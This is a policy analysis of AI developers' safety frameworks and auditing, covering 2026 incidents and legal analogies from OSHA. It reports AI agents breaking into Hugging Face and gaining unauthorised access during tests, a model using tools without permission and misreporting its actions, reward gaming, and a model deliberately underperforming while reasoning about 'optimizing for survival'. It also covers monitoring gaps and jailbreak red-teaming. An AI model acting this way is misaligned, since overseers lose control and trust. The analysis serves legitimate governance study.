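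A second dispute concerned the High rating. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when staff use a High model on a large scale internally. When critics accused the company in February of skipping these safeguards for an earlier model, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The July agents reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were this time.

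The dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) show how slowly the company recognised the danger:

- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to unusual activity by agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, a second alert led them to an internal service that the agents had compromised. OpenAI took the service offline and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.
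- From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected more suspicious activity. The next day it linked this to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment.
- By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

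Larkmoor's catch-all probably would not have helped in June. Its duty applies when a risk "appears" unacceptable, and the people who looked at the evidence thought the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing. Better monitoring could have helped more. OpenAI admitted in August that its system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions had not covered every research run in which models used tools.

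OpenAI later replayed the July records through an expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. The system's response to a new incident in September is more impressive, because it flagged the incident within 15 minutes and someone began to review the alert three minutes later. In the terms of the model, OpenAI seems to have raised its chance of noticing without publishing a new clause.

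Outsiders could confirm the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI then had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and worked with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not describe either piece of work as a check on whether it had followed its framework. Its technical report cites no clause as the reason for the late July shutdowns.

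### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest example of a company acting on a listed commitment came on 7 August. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, it paused whatever internal work on the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It cited the framework's threshold and acted more than three weeks before concluding that Astra had crossed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, which confirms the notice but not the test results behind it.

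The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August was broader, and its basis is less clear. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra as its main reasons, and added that its rapid research progress had made the work more urgent. But according to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

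The Critical threshold could explain a halt to Astra, but not a halt to other models that had not reached that threshold. OpenAI has not said which parts of the pause the framework required.

A third pause followed on 20 September, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese outlet ITHome (2026). Neither account mentions a threshold. In November, OpenAI said it pauses training "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", a reason that could cover any danger.

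This looks a lot like a catch-all in practice, but OpenAI decides what its standards are and when it has met them. No outside organisation appears to have confirmed that the work stopped or that it was safe to resume. OpenAI has the same difficulty checking on its rivals. According to InfoCom, it complained that it had accepted the competitive disadvantage of pausing without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

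### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but more willing to use outside tools without permission.

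This is the 2026 decision that comes closest to what a catch-all is supposed to achieve. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas, and neither deception nor acting without permission is among them. The nearest entry is the Research Category for models that undermine their safeguards, which matters mainly if the model is also dangerous in a tracked area. OpenAI also lists loss of control in its separate document on legal requirements. No press account quotes Jain citing either provision or reports how OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Astra for cybersecurity.

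An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is also a worse product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons even if it had no safety framework. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat an unlisted danger that customers would never notice.

Outsiders have little evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* attributes the findings to internal tests, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the standard the model failed to meet. Outsiders can see that the release did not happen. But OpenAI still plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell whether a later version has met the standard or OpenAI has lowered it.

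### Anthropic's paused evaluations and training

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during hacking tests in a third party's environment. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

In response, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, it also stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review.

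In the post, Anthropic does not mention any threshold or clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The current policy has no cyber threshold. The nearest one is for misaligned systems, and Anthropic did not say whether the incidents came close to it. The promise to "strongly consider pausing" would have fitted the situation well, but Anthropic did not cite it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had any influence.

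Anthropic's main problem, like OpenAI's, was noticing the incidents. According to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In its August post, it explained that for most hacking tests, it had run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had run.

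Outsiders know more about this case than about OpenAI's pauses, because the Institute itself reported the August incident. But Nolan's (2026) account of Anthropic's pause relied on the company's own announcement, and an independent review by METR was still only planned at the time.

Anthropic also revealed that it had intervened earlier in the year, before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. The company noticed and acted on a danger without outside pressure, but outsiders learned of it only months later, and only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

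These cases are a poor basis for estimating *g* because they include only dangers that somebody eventually noticed, and the estimate depends most on dangers that nobody has noticed.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and his colleagues, who wrote in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series but speak only for themselves, think developers have skipped this problem. They argue that a framework should require a company to estimate the total risk of its work and stop if that risk exceeds the benefits. The frameworks they reviewed instead identify particular dangers and apply safeguards to each. Going ahead on that basis makes sense only if all the other dangers together pose very little risk, and they found no developer that had made this case.

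It is important to add up the risks from unlisted dangers. Collman and his colleagues note that the "compelling case" Anthropic then had to make about overlooked threats left out their combined risk. Suppose Larkmoor faces thirty unlisted dangers, each with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its managers could truthfully call each one insubstantial, but the thirty together would account for the whole 0.30 percent in the table.

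Their remedy is for developers to publish numbers for their total risk, the chance that their tests miss a dangerous capability, the reliability of their safeguards, and the residual risk they will accept. For unforeseen dangers, a rough guess would be enough, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2 percent chance. Outsiders couldn't verify such a guess, but they could at least dispute it and see whether it changed after an incident like those of July.

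Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction by publicly raising a risk estimate when things got worse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But without a number, nobody can tell how much risk "low" means.

Collman and his colleagues go further and predict that an honest estimate would show that continuing to develop more capable models is reckless. Readers can reject that prediction and still accept the narrower point that a company which has not estimated the risk outside its list has no basis for treating that risk as small.

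Critics of OpenAI's 2023 promise to look for unknown categories of risk "as they emerge" reply that a developer also needs protection before it has identified the danger. A catch-all would not satisfy them on its own, because one that applies only after somebody notices a danger has the same gap. Blanket precautions do better. For instance, OpenAI now thinks the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access, which limits what a model can do whether or not anyone has worked out what it might attempt.

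The objection to a catch-all clause is that it may be too broad to guide anyone. Under Meta's framework, a catastrophe counts only if staff can trace how a model would cause it and simulate the scenario. Meta defends this as an "implementable, evidence-led approach". An engineer can test for a specific scenario, but if she is told to prevent any unacceptable risk, she doesn't know what to test or when to stop. The staff who looked at the June alert were in roughly that position.

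Collman and his colleagues answer that failing to trace a path to catastrophe is only some evidence that none exists. They are right, but this does not help the engineer. That is a good argument against relying on a general duty to direct everyday work, but a much weaker one against keeping it as a backstop for dangers that are not on the list.

OpenAI's plans after the attack suggest a middle course. The technical report describes a protocol that will specify who can decide to pause the work and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. These triggers specify what a model does but not what catastrophe it might lead to, so the person on call could use them to decide what to do about a danger that nobody has yet described.

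## Why is a general duty hard to audit?

A general duty such as Larkmoor's catch-all is hard to audit because outsiders cannot independently tell when it applied or what it would have required. Listed commitments have some of the same problems, as a dispute over an OpenAI model in early 2026 showed, but outsiders can at least point to the words they disagree about. However, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that precise promises can be unworkable.

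*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows three conditions for accountability from political theory: outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation did, a competent body must be able to make the organisation justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A general duty makes the first condition hard to meet.

### The developer's opinion as the trigger

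Larkmoor's catch-all applies when a risk "appears" unacceptable. If nobody at Larkmoor thinks a model's risk is unacceptable, the company can claim that the duty never applied, however dangerous the model is. An auditor can do little more than ask the managers what they believed. If they say they weren't worried, she needs evidence, such as an alarmed email, to contradict them. The clause also gives a company a reason not to investigate dangers, since its managers are unlikely to form an opinion about a risk they never examined.

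Developers also decide what their frameworks mean. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic let its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer resolve unintended ambiguities, and promised to try to clarify the wording in the next update. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in ambiguous cases whether the framework covers a model. Somebody has to make these decisions, and company staff know the models best, but an outsider who thinks the company has misread its own promise can appeal only to the people who interpreted it.

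### Breaches that leave no trace

A company usually breaches a general duty by doing nothing, and Larkmoor's catch-all requires no document whose absence would reveal this.

Records tend to begin when someone raises a concern. OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports that its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. This gives an auditor a good record of a danger only if someone brought it to the group for discussion. The response to the June alert before the Hugging Face attack would be fairly easy to audit, because staff looked at the evidence and advised against stopping the test. Without the alert, an auditor would have had only the raw logs of the agents' activity, with no indication of which parts mattered.

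### No agreed measure of "unacceptable"

If the auditor finds a danger that Larkmoor's managers discussed and dismissed, she still has to show that it was unacceptable, and even a single company can use more than one threshold for that. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would meet the second threshold but not the first.

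These figures also describe only the size of a harm. They don't specify how likely the harm must be before a company should act, or whether the company should compare its model with a world without AI or with one that already contains its rivals' models.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 shows how much room this leaves. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that consistently get a model to produce forbidden content. Red teams spent 1,375 hours on the search and found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78 percent of test requests within 200 attempts.

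OpenAI still concluded that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. It argued that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that its monitoring could catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. Under Larkmoor's listed commitment, a single successful attack on the safeguards would have blocked the release. OpenAI may have been right, since its red teams were attacking only one of several layers of protection. But an auditor who thought otherwise would have no agreed figure to compare with the six jailbreaks.

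### Confidential evidence

OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards summarises an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic kept its list of worrying weapons capabilities confidential for similar reasons, but planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

Secrecy affects listed commitments too, but an auditor can ask narrow questions about them. Larkmoor, for example, could reveal its score in the biology trial without revealing the underlying biology. To audit the catch-all, the auditor would have to see everything that might reasonably have worried someone, which is much more to ask of a company.

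Even with full access, an auditor might misjudge what an AI system can do, because the system may behave differently when someone is evaluating it. Rost distinguishes this problem from trade secrets, which a company can disclose. The GPT-5.3-Codex report contains a possible example. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

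### Judging with hindsight

Auditors usually know how a decision turned out, and this can distort their judgement. An ambiguous alert can look like an obvious warning after an accident, and a reckless decision can look sensible if nothing goes wrong. Suppose Larkmoor releases a model that its own staff give a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If their estimate is right, there is no catastrophe nineteen times out of twenty, and the auditor sees a successful release.

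A test score is less vulnerable to this problem. If 25 percent of participants succeeded in the biology trial, the result exceeds Larkmoor's 10 percent limit both before and after the release. But to judge fairly whether Larkmoor complied with the catch-all, the auditor has to work out how the risk looked to people who didn't know what would happen next, and she may have to rely on what they tell her later.

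### An illustrative audit

An example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles weaken an audit. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent chance that Larkmoor breached its catch-all last year. She then finds the minutes of a meeting at which managers reviewed the company's overall risk and judged it acceptable. Suppose 95 percent of companies that complied with their catch-all would have such minutes, as would 85 percent of those that breached it. The second figure is high because managers who had overlooked a serious danger would usually write much the same minutes.

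Among 1,000 hypothetical companies in Larkmoor's position, 900 kept the promise and 100 broke it. Of those that kept it, 855 have the file, as do 85 of those that broke it. About 9 percent of the 940 companies with a reassuring file are therefore in breach, compared with 10 percent of all 1,000, so the auditor learns almost nothing from finding one.

Now suppose she uses a specific test to audit a listed commitment, again with a 10 percent chance of breach. Companies that kept the commitment pass 95 percent of the time, and companies that broke it pass 20 percent of the time. A pass lowers the chance of breach to about 2.3 percent.

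| Evidence | Found in compliant companies | Found in companies in breach | Chance of breach if she finds it | Chance of breach if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring file | 855 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 9.0% | 25% |
| Passed test | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 2.3% | 64% |

If compliant companies produce the evidence with probability *c* and companies in breach produce it with probability *b*, finding it changes the chance of breach from 10 percent to 0.1*b* / (0.1*b* + 0.9*c*). The new chance depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*. When the two are nearly equal, the evidence barely changes the chance of breach, however thorough it looks.

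The last column shows that a failed test makes a breach more likely than not, which would justify a serious investigation. A missing file is suspicious, but three out of four companies without one have kept their promise.

Collecting more paperwork closes the gap slowly. The auditor would need about 14 independent, reassuring files to learn as much as she does from one passed test. The files would rarely be independent, because the same managers would write most of them and repeat the same mistakes.

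The calculation is also generous to the catch-all, because it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Listed commitments don't always have a clear test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch, and within days a watchdog group accused the company of skipping safeguards that this rating required.

The argument depends on the layout of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For each capability threshold, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These protections are supposed to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by deceiving its overseers, when staff use it widely inside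 the company.

The condition OpenAI later relied on is in the risk column. There, OpenAI explains that a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine its control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. So the framework could mean either of two things:

- Every High cyber model needs the protections before large-scale internal use, and the mention of autonomy helps to explain why.
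- Only a High cyber model that also has long-range autonomy needs them.

In the safety report published with the model on 5 February, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended the second meaning. It promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework.

OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. It was monitoring staff use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be enough for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment might require.

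*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore also the California law that makes large developers follow theirs. The watchdog argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that even if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

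OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. Its spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. A reader who wants to know which safeguards OpenAI requires would naturally look in the safeguards column. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that its protections against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that a model without much autonomy still needs the assessment but should pass it more easily.

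The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading some support, however. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model is also High in any tracked area. That requirement would add little for cyber models if they all needed the safeguards anyway. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists the safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability but adds the word "probably".

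It was also debatable whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI reported that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

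I have found no official ruling either way in the press coverage of the dispute.

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July, after the Hugging Face attack, but her article mentions no decision by a regulator or court.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) was published several months before the dispute. The case gives some support to the claim in its title, because OpenAI was able to release the model by interpreting a requirement in its own favour. But the wording still helped outsiders, who within five days of the release had identified a particular safeguard that seemed to be missing. The disagreement was about what one table meant and how autonomous one model was. If OpenAI had promised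 only "appropriate" safeguards, its critics would have found it much harder to identify a missing one.

### What a third-party review can establish

An independent reviewer with access to OpenAI's files could have resolved part of this dispute by checking whether a report on misalignment safeguards existed, what evidence of autonomy the Safety Advisory Group saw, and whether anyone at OpenAI had read the requirement as conditional before the model was ready. But she could not have settled what the framework meant unless OpenAI had agreed to accept her interpretation.

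Homewood and colleagues draw roughly this division between compliance and adequacy. A compliance review works best on specified steps, but a catch-all consists almost entirely of judgement. A reviewer of Larkmoor's catch-all could confirm that managers met and discussed the company's overall risk, but she would end up with only the reassuring file from the illustrative audit.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, and limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have checked, for instance, whether the company:

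- carried out a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable", which Anthropic defined partly by a fourfold increase in a measure of training compute
- shared its decision to deploy a model with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead
- re-approved its stricter safeguards at least once a year.

She could also have checked that Anthropic had written a case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but judging whether the case was "compelling" would have been outside her remit.

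Anthropic did not explain the limit in the policy, but it noted that nobody had reviewed a policy like this before and that it expected to revise the list of commitments under review. It may therefore have wanted to start with the easier part. A review of outcomes would also have required outsiders to question technical judgements when, as Anthropic admitted, the science of testing models was immature.

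The outside reviewer looked only at procedure, but the most important questions were about outcomes, because Anthropic had already made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" in October 2024. The requirements described the level of protection that safeguards had to reach instead of listing particular measures, which let the company adapt as it learned more.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic added a promise to appoint experts without major conflicts of interest, show them its Risk Reports with few or no redactions, and let them publicly assess its reasoning and decisions. This is much closer to an adequacy review, but the policy requires it only in certain circumstances. Anthropic said in February 2026 that these did not yet apply to its models, although it was already running pilots.

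### The case against rigid promises

The same version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic gave two reasons that bear on whether precise promises work. One was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

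The other reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and worked on the new version, also argued that if concluding that a model is dangerous would force a company to stop for years, its staff are under constant pressure to conclude that the model is safe. He expected risk assessments to be more honest under a policy where the company describes its risk and faces no automatic penalty for what it reports. This matters for auditing because outsiders depend on those assessments.

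Karnofsky also thought that a company should make a rigid promise only if it is confident that keeping the promise will be right. He accepted that a company might sometimes be right to pause alone, but he could not define the circumstances in advance because they would depend on politics and on who found the evidence convincing. He still saw value in targets. He thought the old policy had pushed Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks because that goal was ambitious but achievable. The new policy therefore includes a roadmap of non-binding public goals that Anthropic promises to grade itself on.

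Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is inconvenient. They argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite its policy whenever a condition is about to apply. Some recalled Anthropic employees telling them the policy was binding, and believed people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of this, that he had always expected major revisions, and that this one had taken about a year of work.

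Others worried that if no company promises to show that its risk is low before going ahead, it will become normal in the industry to go ahead without showing this. Other developers may also take Anthropic's recommendations less seriously if Anthropic doesn't follow them itself.

Karnofsky is probably right that severe consequences distort a company's assessment of its own models. But the usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to have someone else make the assessment, which would reduce the pressure without giving up the promise. He answers that such outside review is still experimental, and that a company could regret relying on it before suitable reviewers exist. That is a good reason to be cautious for now, but a weaker one to abandon the promise permanently.

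The episode also shows that precise promises are useful even after a company abandons them. Anthropic had written down when it would pause, so its critics could see exactly what it had withdrawn. A company with only Larkmoor's catch-all could have changed its plans in the same way without editing its framework.

### Promises kept only in letter

A company can also satisfy the wording of a precise promise while defeating its purpose. Larkmoor could hire a mediocre red team, which would try honestly for 20 working days and fail. It could also give the participants in its biology trial such poor instructions that the model helped them little, then file a score of 8 percent. A reviewer who checked only the required documents would mark "yes" both times.

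Companies can also make a promise easier to keep by redefining it. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have solved its problem with the higher safeguards by defining them in ways that "made compliance easy to achieve", but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

One of Anthropic's earlier revisions raises a similar suspicion. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard they had to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. The change may have been reasonable, and Anthropic recorded it in a public change log. But a reviewer who checked only whether the company met its standard would not have noticed that the standard had become easier to meet.

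In the illustrative audit, a passed test was informative because only 20 percent of companies in breach could pass it. If companies learned to pass without keeping the promise and this share rose to 60 percent, a pass would lower the chance of breach only to about 6.6 percent. At 85 percent, the test would be no more informative than the reassuring file.

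## How have law and other safety fields made general duties enforceable?

American and British regulators have enforced general safety duties against employers for about fifty years, although these duties are nearly as open as Larkmoor's catch-all. This has worked partly because inspectors and courts back the duties, and partly because each country made its duty easier to apply. The American duty covers only hazards that the employer or its industry already recognises, and in Britain the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Frontier AI has few of these supports, and copying the American limit would leave out the unforeseen dangers that developers need a catch-all to cover.

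### Rules, standards and how often they apply

Lawyers call "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" a rule and "drive at a safe speed" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court works out much of what a standard requires afterwards, for example when it decides whether 50 miles an hour was safe on a wet road. Either kind can be short or detailed. Larkmoor's listed commitment is close to a rule, and its catch-all is a standard.

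Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. Standards cost more to use, because everyone they cover has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to work out the answer. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends mostly on how often people apply the law. If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* per use, and a standard costs *S* to write and *s* per use, the rule is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

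Suppose a rule about one dangerous capability costs $2 million to research and write and $20,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $120,000 each time. The rule becomes cheaper after 19 uses. Over 100 uses, the rule costs $4 million in total and the standard costs $12.1 million.

For rare dangers, however, a standard costs less than a rule. If a danger has only a 5 percent chance of ever arising, and would arise only once, the expected cost of a rule is about $2 million and that of a standard is $106,000. One standard can also cover many dangers. Fifty rules for fifty such dangers would cost about $100 million, while a single standard covering them all would cost about $400,000. On these figures, a lawmaker should write rules for the common dangers and leave the rare ones to a general duty.

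This reasoning is harder to apply to catastrophes. A standard influences behaviour mainly because a court may later judge whether it was met, and a company has less to fear from that judgement if it could never pay for the damage. Suppose Larkmoor is worth $10 billion and causes $100 billion of harm. It could pay for at most a tenth of that harm. There would also be very few court decisions about engineered pandemics to show companies what "safe" means, whereas drivers can learn this from years of decisions about other drivers.

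It is also unclear what counts as a use of the catch-all. Catastrophes are rare, but Larkmoor has to decide whether its overall risk is acceptable every time it trains or releases a model. If each of those decisions counts, the clause may be burdensome after all.

The case for a standard is stronger when a danger is unforeseen than when it is rare. Lawmakers cannot write a rule for a danger nobody has thought of, so without a standard, no law would cover it. This is true no matter how expensive the standard is to apply.

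### What the parties can see and what a court can verify

Economists who study contracts have asked why anyone would rely on a promise whose breach is hard to prove. They distinguish what the parties can observe from what a court can verify. Suppose a hospital hires a company to maintain its computers, and the engineers do the minimum. Hospital staff may notice this every week, but the hospital would need logs, witnesses and probably an expert to win a lawsuit.

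The usual assumption was that people do not write contracts that depend on facts they could not prove. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, set out to explain why they do. An earlier draft, *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design*, points out that commercial contracts are full of vague terms. It defines a fact as nonverifiable if proving it in court would cost more than the gain from including it in the contract. Verifiability therefore depends partly on the cost of proof. If a promise about the engineers' work is worth $200,000 to the hospital and proving a breach costs $300,000, the promise is nonverifiable. Better logs that cut the cost of proof to $50,000 would make the same promise verifiable.

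Scott and Triantis divide the cost of a contract between the "front end", when the parties negotiate and write it, and the "back end", when they litigate it. Precise terms cost more to write than vague ones but less to litigate. Because the parties pay litigation costs only if they go to court, a vague term can be cheaper overall. For example, if a precise clause costs $50,000 to negotiate and a vague one carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 million lawsuit, the vague clause has an expected cost of only $20,000.

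Whether a contract term is precise or vague, a court can't observe effort directly, so it relies on proxies such as hours worked or money spent. A precise term sets the proxies in advance, while a vague one leaves the choice until a dispute has begun, when the parties know much more about what went wrong and which evidence would reveal it. The parties can also agree in advance which side has to prove its case and how strong the proof must be, which Scott and Triantis argue can make vague terms cheaper to enforce.

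This defence of vague terms depends on someone being able to enforce them later. The hospital can sue, so the company has some reason to do decent work even though the contract never defines it. Usually, no other party can sue a developer over its voluntary framework. When Larkmoor promises "appropriate measures", it avoids having to work out what they are, and it may never face consequences for the vagueness unless a law attaches some to the promise.

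The public also knows less than the hospital does. A customer usually sees at least some of the work it pays for, but outsiders rarely see what a developer found in its tests or which warnings it dismissed. In contract theory's terms, much of what matters about a catch-all is unobservable to the public as well as unverifiable.

### The American general duty clause

In section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress required employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this general duty clause. As the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains, employers must also follow OSHA's specific standards, and OSHA treats both kinds of duty the same way when it handles complaints, inspects workplaces and issues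 citations. The clause adds a duty where the specific standards leave a gap.

The courts had to decide fairly early how far the duty went. On 16 September 1971, a foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader as it went down a dirt ramp. The engine stalled, he jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. This account comes from *National Realty & Construction Company, Inc*, by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent agency that hears disputes over OSHA's citations. The company had an oral policy against riding on equipment, according to Quimbee's case summary, *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*.

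The Commission held the company responsible, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in 1973. It accepted that riding on the loader was dangerous, but found that the government had not shown what the company should have done to prevent it beyond its existing policy. The judges reasoned that Congress had meant the duty "to be an achievable one", so an employer must exclude every preventable hazard but does not have to guarantee that no foreman will ever ignore the rules.

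Later decisions turned this reasoning into a four-part test. To prove a violation, the government has to show that:

- something in the workplace was a hazard to an employee
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
- it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or had already done so
- the employer had a feasible way to remove it or materially reduce it.

The government must also show that a reasonably prudent employer who knew the industry would have taken the measures named in the citation.

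These requirements replace words such as "unacceptable" and "appropriate" with questions that witnesses and documents can help answer. They also solve part of the problem with Larkmoor's trigger, which applies only if a risk "appears" unacceptable to Larkmoor. An American employer can't avoid the general duty clause by failing to think about a danger, because it is enough that the rest of its industry recognises the danger.

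However, the clause doesn't apply if neither the employer nor the industry recognises a danger. It covers hazards that OSHA has not listed but not hazards that nobody has foreseen, whereas a developer's catch-all is supposed to cover both.

### How OSHA won against SeaWorld

In 2010, a killer whale pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show in Orlando, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard for work with killer whales, so it cited her employer, SeaWorld, under the general duty clause. The D.C. Circuit upheld the citation by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014).

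SeaWorld argued that its training had brought the risk under control, so no recognised hazard remained. The strongest evidence against this was the company's own records of whales biting trainers, lunging at them and pulling them into the water, sometimes without any of the warning signs staff had learned to look for. In 2006, a whale repeatedly held a trainer underwater over about ten minutes. SeaWorld also had special rules for Tilikum, who had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and its managers had repeatedly urged caution around killer whales in general.

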